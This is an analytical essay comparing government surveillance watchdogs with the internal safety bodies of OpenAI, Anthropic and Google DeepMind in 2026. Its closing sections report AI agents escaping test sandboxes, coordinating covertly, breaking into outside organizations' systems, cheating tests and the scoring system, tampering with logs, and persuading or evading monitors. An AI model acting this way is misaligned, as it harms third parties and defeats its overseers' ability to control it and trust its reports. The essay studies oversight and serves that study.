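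The earlier case of Helena Maleno, an activist in Spain who alerts authorities to migrants in danger at sea, shows how the harm can happen. She appeared in three Frontex reports from 2015 and 2016, which Spanish police obtained from Europol. A Spanish prosecutor dismissed the case against her in 2017, but the police had her file sent to Morocco, where a judge questioned her about the Frontex reports. A court there acquitted her in 2019.

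The old data remained in Europol's files after new transfers stopped. In January 2025, Frontex notified Europol of the unlawful transfers, and Wiewiórowski said Europol then had to identify the data and erase or restrict it. A Europol spokesman answered that the reprimand of Frontex did not make Europol's own use of the data unlawful, and did not say whether Europol would delete any of it. An EDPS order might not settle such a dispute. In January 2022, the EDPS ordered Europol to delete a different collection of data, but the member states and the Commission backed a change in the law that let Europol avoid doing so, BIRN reported.

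### The officer's new role and the position in 2026

After the audit, Frontex would share personal data with Europol only in response to specific, justified requests. Each transfer also needed approval from Perez, who had warned about such transfers in 2021. By May 2025 Europol had made 18 requests, and she had approved four. The approval requirement gave her leverage, but it also made her partly responsible for decisions that a data protection officer is supposed to check. In July 2025 Solomon described her as the "then-head" of the data protection office, which suggests she had left, but Solomon gave no reason.

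By mid-2025 Frontex was also reportedly letting its fundamental rights monitors into debriefing interviews. That March, the fundamental rights officer had warned the management board that authorities were using the interviews in criminal investigations of the migrants themselves. Frontex had adopted new interview procedures in 2024, but they were not binding, and it had not yet carried out all of the EDPS's recommendations.

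EU agencies need the EDPS's consent before dismissing a data protection officer, but this rule offers limited protection if the EDPS finds out afterward. On September 1, 2025, the EDPS learned that the European Defence Agency had decided to dismiss its data protection officer before the end of the term, and it investigated (EDPS, 2025). In January 2026 the EDPS adopted binding rules on how agencies, including Frontex, must request consent (EDPS, 2026).

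Wiewiórowski's five-year term as regulator had begun in December 2019, and in February 2026 the EU was still choosing who would serve the next term. Like the acting inspectors general in the United States, he was supervising powerful agencies without a settled term.

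## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The rules on dismissal explain only part of what happened in these conflicts. Frontex's data protection officer was harder to dismiss than any of the American watchdogs, but management overruled her. The secretary of homeland security could dismiss the chief privacy officer at any time, yet the DHS Privacy Office published a report on ADVISE that embarrassed the department. The table compares all seven cases. Where a case involved two watchdogs or two programs, the cells cover both.

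| Case | Who could dismiss the watchdog | Who set its budget | What it could see | Sign-off required? | Outside recipient | What happened to the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADVISE: DHS Privacy Office and DHS IG | Secretary (privacy officer); president (IG) | DHS; Congress for the IG | At first, what managers reported; later, the pilots themselves | Yes, but managers skipped it | Congress and the public | Suspended in March 2007, dropped that September |
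| NSA: its own IG on STELLARWIND, the Pentagon's IG on Trailblazer | NSA director; president | NSA; Congress for the Pentagon's IG | STELLARWIND: nothing for ten months, then operations but not the legal opinion. Trailblazer: ample access | No | STELLARWIND: the White House, and Congress only after it ended. Trailblazer: people with clearances | STELLARWIND moved under court orders by 2007; the NSA abandoned Trailblazer in 2006 |
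| FBI: Justice Department IG | President | Congress | Sensitive records without argument until 2010, then with delays until 2016 | No | Congress and the public | FBI banned exigent letters but kept national security letters; limits on Section 702 searches came mainly from others |
| Phone records and Section 702: PCLOB | President, though the courts have not settled this | Congress | Classified records, but no subpoena power of its own | No | President, Congress and the public | Bulk collection of phone records ended in 2015; Section 702 continued under tighter rules |
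| Mobile Fortify: CRCL and DHS Privacy Office | President (CRCL); secretary (privacy officer) | DHS | A questionnaire about the app; CRCL had no investigators left | Yes, but ICE went ahead without it | Congress, and the public through records requests | Agents used it without an assessment of its own |
| Location data: DHS IG | President | Congress | Contracts and search practices in the first review; agencies later refused or withdrew database access | No | Congress and the public | Purchases stopped by January 2024; ICE bought a new tool in 2025 |
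| Frontex: data protection officer | Frontex, with the EDPS's consent | Frontex | Draft rules, sometimes at short notice | No, until she gained approval over transfers to Europol | EDPS | Expansion suspended in 2022, automatic transfers stopped in 2023 |

### Does independence predict results?

If independence determined a watchdog's influence, the offices that were hardest to dismiss or direct would have brought about the most change. Several cases fit this pattern. The Justice Department's inspector general did not answer to the FBI, and his findings ended its use of exigent letters. PCLOB was outside every agency it reviewed and helped end the bulk collection of phone records. The NSA's inspector general, whom the agency's director had chosen, accepted the legal basis of STELLARWIND. CRCL had little protection, and a homeland security secretary laid off nearly all its staff.

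Other cases do not fit this pattern. The Pentagon's inspector general was independent of the NSA, but the NSA accepted none of the recommendations in the Trailblazer audit in full. Joseph Cuffari, the DHS inspector general, had the same legal protection in 2023, when DHS agencies were giving up location data, as in 2026, when they were keeping him out of databases. The lawyers who uncovered the FBI's improper Section 702 searches worked for the attorney general, who oversees the FBI.

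The law professor Shirin Sinnar makes a more careful version of the claim in *Institutionalizing Rights in the National Security Executive* (2015), based partly on interviews with more than 40 officials, congressional staff and lawyers. Sinnar distinguishes "internal advisors" such as CRCL, which comment on policies as officials write them, from "external reviewers" such as the Justice Department's inspector general. External reviewers examine programs already running and can take their findings to Congress and the public. Sinnar tentatively concludes that they are better placed to change policy because they can use outside pressure.

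The cases broadly support this, but external reviewers have since proved easier to remove than they may have seemed in 2015. None of the three offices Sinnar studied had explicit legal protection against dismissal without cause. Pasternak found that President Trump has removed more inspectors general than all other presidents combined.

Independence also leaves an inspector general free to ignore surveillance. From 2006 through 2014, the Justice Department's inspector general listed civil liberties among the department's top management challenges every year. The inspectors general at Defense, Homeland Security and State never did, even though Defense had the Abu Ghraib prisoner abuse scandal. Sinnar also counted citations of each inspector general in the American Civil Liberties Union's national security press releases between 2001 and 2011, and found 94 for Justice, 18 for the CIA, four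 for Homeland Security and two for Defense.

Press releases are a crude measure, but the gap is very large for offices with broadly similar powers. Much of it is probably due to Glenn Fine, the Justice Department's inspector general for that decade. He expanded a special investigations unit from five people to 30 and staffed it with former prosecutors and civil rights lawyers.

### Does budget?

Lack of money explains some of the failures. In 2003 the DHS Privacy Office was too small to give ADVISE much attention. CRCL's investigations collapsed along with its staff. By contrast, the Justice Department's inspector general had about 400 staff and $85 million a year in the mid-2010s.

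But a bigger budget did not reliably bring more influence. In 2014 CRCL had 104 staff and a budget of just over $20 million, more than six times PCLOB's, and it still struggled to affect national security policy. PCLOB had seven employees that May, four months after it published its report on phone records. The comparison is a little unfair to CRCL, which also handled complaints and the department's equal employment work, while PCLOB could concentrate on two programs under national debate.

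An office's source of funding also affects what it can say about its budget. An inspector general may tell Congress that the president's request is too small. According to Sinnar, Schlanger, who ran CRCL from 2010 to 2012, said offices like hers could not. If someone in a congressional briefing asked whether CRCL needed more money than the president had requested, the public answer had to be no.

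### Does access?

Access does best of the three, partly for the trivial reason that nobody can challenge a program they have not heard of. The Privacy Office missed the ADVISE pilots, and the NSA's inspector general missed STELLARWIND's first ten months. When watchdogs could look for themselves, they found things nobody else had reported, such as the possible breaches Fine's staff saw in the FBI's case files.

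In several cases, good access was not enough to ensure influence over decisions. The Pentagon's auditors understood Trailblazer's problems well, but the NSA's director disagreed with their assessment. Nayra Perez read Frontex's draft rules, but management left about half of her recommendations unanswered. The Mobile Fortify questionnaire was accurate but did not delay the app.

The timing of access also mattered. The Privacy Office investigated the longest ADVISE pilot only years after it had begun, and PCLOB was similarly late in investigating the phone records program. The offices could still end these practices at that point, but it was too late to prevent them.

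### Someone outside who would act

The outcomes of these cases match whether anyone outside the agency was willing and able to act on the watchdog's findings better than they match its independence, budget or access. Congress had ordered the review of national security letters and held hearings on the results. The law behind bulk phone records collection was about to expire, so Congress had to vote. The EDPS could ban Frontex from processing data, and the surveillance court could refuse to approve the FBI's search rules. Nobody in a similar position acted on the Trailblazer audit or held back Mobile Fortify.

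Cuffari's dispute fits this explanation least well, because senators from both parties took up his complaint and he still does not appear to have regained his access.

Schlanger's *Offices of Goodness* had already argued something similar, that an internal office needs influence over its agency and commitment to its own purpose, and that both depend on reinforcement from Congress, the White House, courts, outside groups or other agencies. The Frontex dispute, the dismissals at PCLOB and the layoffs at CRCL all came after it was published, so they are a small test of its argument, which holds up fairly well.

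### How much seven cases can support

Trailblazer alone is enough to show that independence and access do not guarantee results. But seven chosen cases cannot show how often an independent or well-funded office succeeds, and six of these are American, with three from one department. Inspectors general tend to have independence, money and access together, so it is hard to tell which of these helped. Most outcomes also had several causes, among them the cost of ADVISE and Edward Snowden's leaks.

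The cases are also a biased sample, because all seven left a public record through an audit, a leak, a lawsuit or a published report. An adviser who persuades a program manager to drop a bad feature before launch leaves almost no record. Sinnar points out that such advice passes through meetings and confidential memos, which the government can often withhold from records requests. Even the people involved may not know which suggestion changed the decision, and an adviser who prevented an embarrassing mistake may not be free to say so.

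A registration program for immigrants from 25 mostly Muslim countries shows how hard it is to judge an adviser's influence. DHS suspended the program in 2011, and CRCL said the complaints it had passed on from community groups "significantly contributed" to the decision. That may be true, but senior officials had been thinking about ending the program since 2006, and newer data systems had made it redundant. The seven cases therefore probably understate what advisers such as CRCL achieve, though nobody can say by how much.

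### Influence without authority

Schlanger lists the tools such an office has, including a place in working groups, the right to sign off on documents, training, complaint investigations and reports to Congress. The office can fail by becoming irrelevant or by being captured, meaning that its staff come to see things as the agency does. Avoiding one danger can make the other worse. Officials may stop inviting an adviser who objects to everything, and an adviser who wants to be invited back has a reason to object less.

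In 2011, for example, while Schlanger was in charge, CRCL reviewed border agents' practice of searching travelers' phones and computers without needing any specific reason to suspect them. It won some procedural changes, and Customs and Border Protection agreed that agents would record why they searched a device. But CRCL concluded that requiring suspicion would be "operationally harmful" without a matching benefit to civil liberties. It relied on "noteworthy" success stories from searches based on officers' hunches, and Sinnar found no sign that CRCL had checked them. PCLOB reached a different view of phone records partly because it tested the government's success stories one at a time.

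Schlanger has defended the recommendations, and Sinnar had earlier coauthored a report criticizing these searches, so neither is neutral. Some of Schlanger's former staff told Sinnar that Schlanger was too reluctant to take disputes to the secretary, and one said the office had "zero influence" over most of the policies it worked on. Schlanger thought such appeals used up a lot of political capital, which is a reasonable concern for an office that will need the secretary's help again.

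CRCL gained one of its strongest powers after DHS overruled it. In 2009 it objected on civil liberties grounds to an intelligence bulletin about right-wing extremism, but DHS issued the bulletin anyway. Republicans in Congress were furious, and DHS then directed CRCL to review the department's intelligence reports for threats to free speech. CRCL went on to review thousands. DHS gave it this regular role only after Congress became angry, although CRCL's objection had not changed.

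In a 2013 review of Schlanger's article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Adrian Vermeule was more impressed by how much these offices achieve. Officials have limited attention, he argued, and often overlook civil liberties simply because nobody in the room mentions them. An adviser with no formal power can fix that, but cannot stop officials who abuse their power deliberately. This distinction helps separate the two DHS cases in which a required sign-off failed. The ADVISE managers misunderstood who had to do the paperwork, and a privacy officer working beside them could probably have corrected them. With Mobile Fortify, the paperwork was correct, but ICE still did not carry out the assessment.

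### Two departments and one privacy law

*Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) compares how two departments applied the same legal requirement to similar technology. Both wanted to put radio chips, which can be read from a distance, into travel documents. The State Department planned to put a chip containing the owner's personal details and photograph in every new US passport. Its public privacy assessment was seven paragraphs long and did not mention the radio technology or any risk from it. Since January 2003, State's staff had been discussing the danger that strangers could secretly read the chips, but the department did not request tests until February 2005, months after finishing the assessment. After public criticism, it added shielding, encryption and a lock code, and the passports came out a year late.

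DHS planned to put chips in the forms that foreign visitors carried across land borders. It wrote an assessment of more than 40 pages that listed the threats and how it would address each one. The chip would hold only a reference number, so a stranger who read it would not learn the visitor's name. DHS's privacy officer also met with privacy and immigration groups, and their concerns affected the design.

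Bamberger and Mulligan suggest three reasons for the difference:

- **Status.** Nuala O'Connor Kelly, the first DHS privacy officer, reported directly to Secretary Tom Ridge and had his support. The law was vague about her independence, and she read it generously, keeping the department and the White House from editing most of her reports.
- **Staff.** She hired lawyers, technologists and people with experience in business, and placed privacy officers inside individual programs, including the one for foreign visitors.
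- **An outside audience.** She persuaded Ridge to set up a committee of outside experts, which met every quarter and questioned officials about their projects.

These advantages depended heavily on Kelly and Ridge. The next secretary moved some authority over privacy to a central policy office. After Kelly left, her post was empty for ten months, and her successor had less expertise and made less use of the office's powers.

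The comparison covers only one project in each department, and the DHS project was not typical. The first ADVISE pilot began in May 2004, between the two assessments of the visitor program, and Kelly's office did not catch it. A respected privacy officer did a great deal for a program that had its own privacy staff, but very little for one whose managers stayed out of contact. The government's statistics did not distinguish good assessments from bad ones. For 2006, DHS reported that 76% of the systems that needed an assessment lacked a complete or current one. The State Department, which counted differently, reported completing 151% of its assessments.

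Bamberger and Mulligan also compare privacy assessments with the environmental impact statements that agencies have had to write since 1970. Many agencies resisted those too, until courts began halting projects with inadequate statements and a White House council issued detailed rules. By 2008 nobody had challenged a privacy assessment in court.

### Finding facts, winning remedies and asking whether a program is wise

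Inspectors general are better at establishing what happened than at helping the people affected. *Protecting Rights from Within?* (Sinnar, 2013) compared five of their reviews at the Justice, Homeland Security and Defense departments and the CIA. The best reviews exposed violations that no court had examined and led agencies to change their procedures. But even the stronger reviews mostly brought no remedy for victims, no consequences for senior officials and few real limits on what the agency could do next.

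The FBI case follows this pattern closely, since the bureau reformed its procedures but kept the power. Exceptions include Fine's 2003 reports on immigrants detained after the September 11 attacks, which led to discipline for prison guards and helped some former detainees win compensation.

Watchdogs have even less success when a dispute is about what the law means, because an agency's general counsel or the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel usually decides the question. The Justice Department's inspector general lost a dispute over his own right to records this way, and the loss stood until Congress changed the law.

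A program can also be lawful and still be a bad idea. Schlanger's *Intelligence Legalism and the National Security Agency's Civil Liberties Gap* (2014) argues that the NSA and its overseers asked whether they could legally do something and neglected to ask whether they should. She traces this to the reforms of the late 1970s, which turned policies into legal rules, had a court enforce some of them and gave lawyers more power. She considers those reforms a real improvement on the earlier lawlessness. But the NSA's large compliance staff worked to make sure the agency followed existing rules, and almost nobody was responsible for proposing rules that would protect people better without unacceptable drawbacks.

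The inspector general's work on STELLARWIND fits her description, since his changes helped analysts stay within the president's order. So does the 2025 review of the FBI, which found that nearly all searches followed the rules but did not decide whether the FBI should be able to search for Americans without a warrant. PCLOB, with its wider mandate, is the clearest exception.

*The Surveillance State's Legalism Isn't About Morals, It's About Manipulating the Rules*, a reply to Schlanger in Just Security, takes a harsher view of the agencies. The NSA's narrow reading of "acquire" under STELLARWIND is a good example of such manipulation. Still, a court can enforce legal rules, which it can't do with broader judgments. The FBI's searches improved largely because there was a legal standard to measure them against.

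### Do these offices lend legitimacy to programs they cannot stop?

Critics of surveillance have some good evidence that internal watchdogs help agencies gain and keep surveillance powers. Congress gave the Justice Department's inspector general a civil liberties role in the Patriot Act, the same law that expanded the government's surveillance powers, and it created CRCL in the law that built DHS. According to Sinnar, members of Congress have said that audits by inspectors general made it easier to pass the Patriot Act's renewal in 2006 and the 2008 law that created Section 702. Agencies have also set up their own offices to head off stricter outside control. The FBI created its compliance office after the scandal over national security letters, and the NSA created its privacy office after Snowden's leaks.

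A watchdog can also reassure people when it should not. The NSA's inspector general judged STELLARWIND lawful without reading the legal opinion behind it, and the Justice Department's lawyers later decided that part of the program was unlawful.

The best reply to this objection is that the offices sometimes produced the oversight Congress had bargained for. The 2006 renewal required the audits that exposed the FBI's misuse of national security letters, and the 2008 law required the inspectors general to review STELLARWIND. Nobody knows whether Congress would have rejected either law without those provisions. If it would have passed them anyway, the audits were a clear gain. The objection is strongest against offices that cannot publish, because the public knows they exist but not what they advised or whether anyone listened.

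### Do they slow urgent work and answer to no voter?

Officials who run security programs make the opposite complaint. DHS called CRCL's staff "internal adversaries", and FBI witnesses worried that fear of penalties was discouraging useful searches. Too much caution could have terrible consequences. Attorney General John Ashcroft told the September 11 commission that a "wall" between investigators was "the single greatest structural cause for September 11". Bamberger and Mulligan describe the wall as a ban on coordination between the FBI and the CIA that reflected civil liberties concerns. Critics add that voters can punish a president for failing to stop an attack but cannot vote out an inspector general or a privacy officer.

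The seven cases contain little direct evidence of harmful delay. The FBI witnesses mostly described other people's caution, and ICE could have kept buying location data if it had completed an assessment. Some harm may still have gone unrecorded, because a missed threat may leave as little trace as a bad program that an adviser quietly prevented. An agency that wants to show that reviews cause harmful delay should record what each review delayed and for how long, and inspectors general should be willing to examine those records.

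The complaint about voters is weaker when an office only advises. Elected officials and the people they appoint still make the decision, and a report to Congress gives other elected officials the facts they need to question it. The managers of secret programs are not elected either. Chertoff and Bulman-Pozen (2025), in *The Administrative State's Second Face*, argue that security and law enforcement agencies already escape many of the checks on ordinary regulators. Courts defer to these agencies more, and the agencies often set policy without asking for public comment. Chertoff and Bulman-Pozen are openly critical of them, but if their description is right, closing the internal offices would remove one of the few remaining checks.

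A watchdog that can forbid something is harder to defend on these grounds. The EDPS is unelected and, unlike PCLOB or an inspector general, can give orders. Even so, legislators can override it by changing the law, as they did for Europol.

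## Internal safety teams at AI developers: their powers, resources and access in 2026

Most of the government watchdogs could only advise, but OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a committee that can halt the release of a model. Anthropic, which develops Claude, and Google DeepMind leave that decision to senior executives or internal councils. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' computers during tests. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs for two months.

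### OpenAI's advisers and the committee above them

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, still in force in September 2026, covers dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Its pre-release process has five steps.

1. Staff run automated tests and write up the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel inside the company, decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or needs deeper testing.
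3. If it has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the model could cause severe harm and how well the protections work.
4. The advisory group recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and may accept whatever risk remains.

The advisory group has little independence. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, picks its chair and can decide without it, since the framework gives the group no power to "filibuster". Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, which makes it harder to overrule the group quietly. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, but OpenAI must announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

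The stronger check is the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. When OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records what OpenAI agreed to in return:

- The committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it.
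- A contract gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, and may attend all the company's board meetings.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders.
- OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.

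The memorandum does not protect the chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, from removal by the nonprofit's board. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that opposed the restructuring, pointed out that every member of that board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, including Sam Altman, the chief executive. The conditions in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) required at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, to be off the company's board within a year. With less than two months left, OpenAI had not named the second one.

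Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had caused other delays by asking for more data. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony is some evidence that the nonprofit has imposed its values on the business. At the time of the restructuring, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a critic, Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence of it ever doing so. OpenAI has not disclosed which models were delayed, for how long, or what worried the committee.

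The committee should have enough money, because the nonprofit's stake in OpenAI is worth close to $200 billion. However, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee's part-time directors have their own staff. The memorandum requires the company to supply people and computing resources that the nonprofit reasonably requests, and if the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee has requested any.

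The committee also has an outside recipient, the California attorney general's office. Members of another nonprofit committee must be available to meet that office twice a year, and senior company officials must be available every quarter. Neither side can end the agreement alone. Unlike the EU's data protection regulator, the attorney general cannot block a dismissal.

### Anthropic's officer and trust

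Anthropic assigns safety decisions to a responsible scaling officer, named after its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for increasingly capable models. Under the version in force during 2025, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. They had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Staff could report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously, and complaints about the officer went to a member of the board.

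On paper, this gives the officer a required sign-off that OpenAI's advisory group lacks. But the policy did not protect the officer from dismissal. The first two holders of the post, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, are both co-founders, who are hard to ignore or dismiss but also have a lot of money tied up in the company's success. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and, according to Time, dropped its promise to stop training a model if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance.

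Anthropic's trust is the body outside management. According to Fortune's October 2026 report on the company's filing to go public, the trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a company that owns a single share. A safety officer who disagreed with the chief executive could therefore appeal to a board that public shareholders did not choose. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended, and no public example exists of the trust settling a dispute over a release.

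### Google DeepMind's internal councils

Google DeepMind is part of a much larger company and has no comparable outside body. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, tests give an early warning when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability. Google's internal councils then review and approve a response plan. A model that reaches such a level can go on general release only after the "appropriate corporate governance function" accepts a safety case, a written argument that the risks are under control. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, led one of the councils, the AGI Safety Council.

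Google requires sign-off, but only from its own employees. Under the framework, Google aims to tell governments if a model poses a serious, unaddressed risk to public safety, and Google decides when that is the case. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's founders had spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, partly because they thought a single company should not control such powerful technology, and that Google had refused.

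| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a release | Chief executive, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Google's internal councils |
| Who could dismiss the safety lead | Company management; the nonprofit's board for the committee chair | Company management | Google |
| Guaranteed resources | Company must support the nonprofit on request | No published guarantee | No published guarantee |
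| Sign-off before release | Committee's contractual approval right | Officer's agreement | Approval of a safety case at dangerous capability levels |
| Who hears disagreement outside management | Safety and Security Committee, attorneys general | Board, mostly elected by the trust | No special body |

### The Superalignment team and the 20% pledge

OpenAI did once promise its safety researchers a budget of computing power. In July 2023 it set up the Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had already secured to this work over those four years. Researchers need computing power to run experiments on large models, and they compete for it with the teams building products.

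Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

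The pledge was loosely worded. It covered only the computing power secured by mid-2023, which would become a small share of OpenAI's total as the company grew. It also ran for four years, so OpenAI could have argued in 2024 that most of it was not yet due. Fortune's sources said there was never a clear way to measure it. Unlike an inspector general, the Superalignment team had nobody outside OpenAI to complain to about its budget.

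OpenAI also disbanded a group in October 2024 that advised on whether the company and the world were ready for advanced AI, and in February 2026 it disbanded a small team that promoted the company's mission.

In the latest case, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI had shut down its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Both sides agree that OpenAI has divided the work by subject among senior staff, and they disagree mostly about what to call the change, as happened with the FBI's Office of Internal Auditing. Subject experts may well run better tests, but Jain now has to notice risks that span several subjects.

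### What OpenAI's staff knew before the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated, each working alone in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Not For Private Gain assembled the sequence from OpenAI's own reports, a conference talk by its researchers and press accounts:

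- From May 12, agents in separate sandboxes exchanged messages on an improvised message board. A team at OpenAI noticed this in May but did not grasp its significance.
- On June 27, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to a cybersecurity test. They advised that stopping the test "was not required".
- On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board, and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7.
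- The agents soon found another way to communicate, and over a weekend they carried out more than 17,000 actions against Hugging Face.
- Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. Only then did OpenAI realize, about a week late, that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI had systems that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI had concentrated monitoring on internal use of its best models and on its largest training runs, which it considered riskier.

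The staff seem to have had the power to stop a model. Around the same time, OpenAI suspended its own employees' access to a different model, built for long tasks, after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring. In the Hugging Face case, the responders had a chance to stop the test on June 27 but misjudged the danger. They would probably have judged it better if monitoring had shown them what the agents were saying to each other.

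OpenAI's formal process also came too late to help. The Safety Advisory Group reviews test results before a model goes into use, but the agents escaped during testing, which did not need the kind of approval that a release required.

The public record does not show who made the June 27 decision or whether the responders told the advisory group. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the Safety and Security Committee knew about the earlier escapes. OpenAI said only that the committee would oversee the subsequent investigation. The head of safety systems had announced his departure days before the attack, but no public evidence connects the two.

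### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI let outsiders examine the incident. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Their report's opening, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), says that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

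*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board, and that within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every task in the test. The agents then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

The investigators had a narrower view of OpenAI. They focused mostly on July 7 to 13, the period that OpenAI had defined as the incident. The message board in May and the decision on June 27 came earlier. They were studying how the agents behaved, so the public still relies largely on OpenAI for what its employees knew. The Pentagon's Trailblazer auditors, by contrast, had examined the conduct of the NSA's managers.

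Since then OpenAI has offered longer access. On November 16, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would work inside the company to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. The program's protocols cover disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI set up the program voluntarily, as a pilot.

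### Anthropic's account of its own break-ins

Anthropic found its first three incidents by reviewing its own records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In these incidents, which Anthropic disclosed on July 30, Claude had broken into the real systems of three organizations. In the tests, a model hunts for hidden information on a fictional network. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the test environment, run by an outside company called Irregular, was connected by mistake.

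Anthropic deserves credit for reviewing old runs and publishing what it found, but its staff had apparently missed the break-ins when they happened. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported another incident on August 4, from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5.

Anthropic's explanation changed over the following weeks. TechSpot reported that the company called the incidents a "failure of operational security" and conceded that its models were not "perfectly aligned". In September Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident and judged the models' behavior to be misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that they were attacking real systems. This corrected, within six weeks, a first explanation that was more favorable to the company. noze's *Anthropic corrects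 the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* points out that the assessment contradicts the July account. The article also describes a monitor that the model's reasoning had persuaded.

METR got broader terms from Anthropic than it had from OpenAI. It could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, whom Anthropic permitted to share confidential information. The agreement ran for eight weeks and could be extended. METR's access could help establish what the responsible scaling officer and the board knew about how the company ran these tests, which Anthropic's disclosures leave unclear.

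Neither company's disclosures give a full count of such events. METR had already documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more of its own (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). It introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally at the same time.

### New stopping powers at OpenAI, and California's lawsuit

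The attack led OpenAI to give its safety staff more power over training and testing. It paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. For models above a certain capability, it also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

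The new rule requires staff to have a reason to let a test continue, whereas on June 27 they had needed a reason to stop it. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The figure matches the Superalignment pledge only by coincidence. Because the monitoring is built into the work, a product team cannot easily claim its computing power for something else.

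By November the company had tightened these controls further. It was monitoring all internal uses that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), and could halt a research job within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026).

The commercial pressure continued. On August 7 OpenAI determined that a new model, GPT-6 Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI had promised an update before any model reached that level, but it was still rewriting the framework on August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28 and released Astra on September 3.

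OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes a reasonable case for releasing Astra. In simulated coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehavior about half as often as the previous model, and OpenAI now requires an alignment test that can block a model even from internal use. The overview also reports that Astra is better at evading monitors when testers instruct it to, which weakens the main safeguard OpenAI added after the attack. It does not mention whether the Safety and Security Committee approved the release. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This would extend review to the stage at which the agents escaped.

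California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The state had accepted OpenAI's promises about safety a year earlier. Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI in June over harm to users, alleging that the company disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside it. No court has ruled on either set of allegations.

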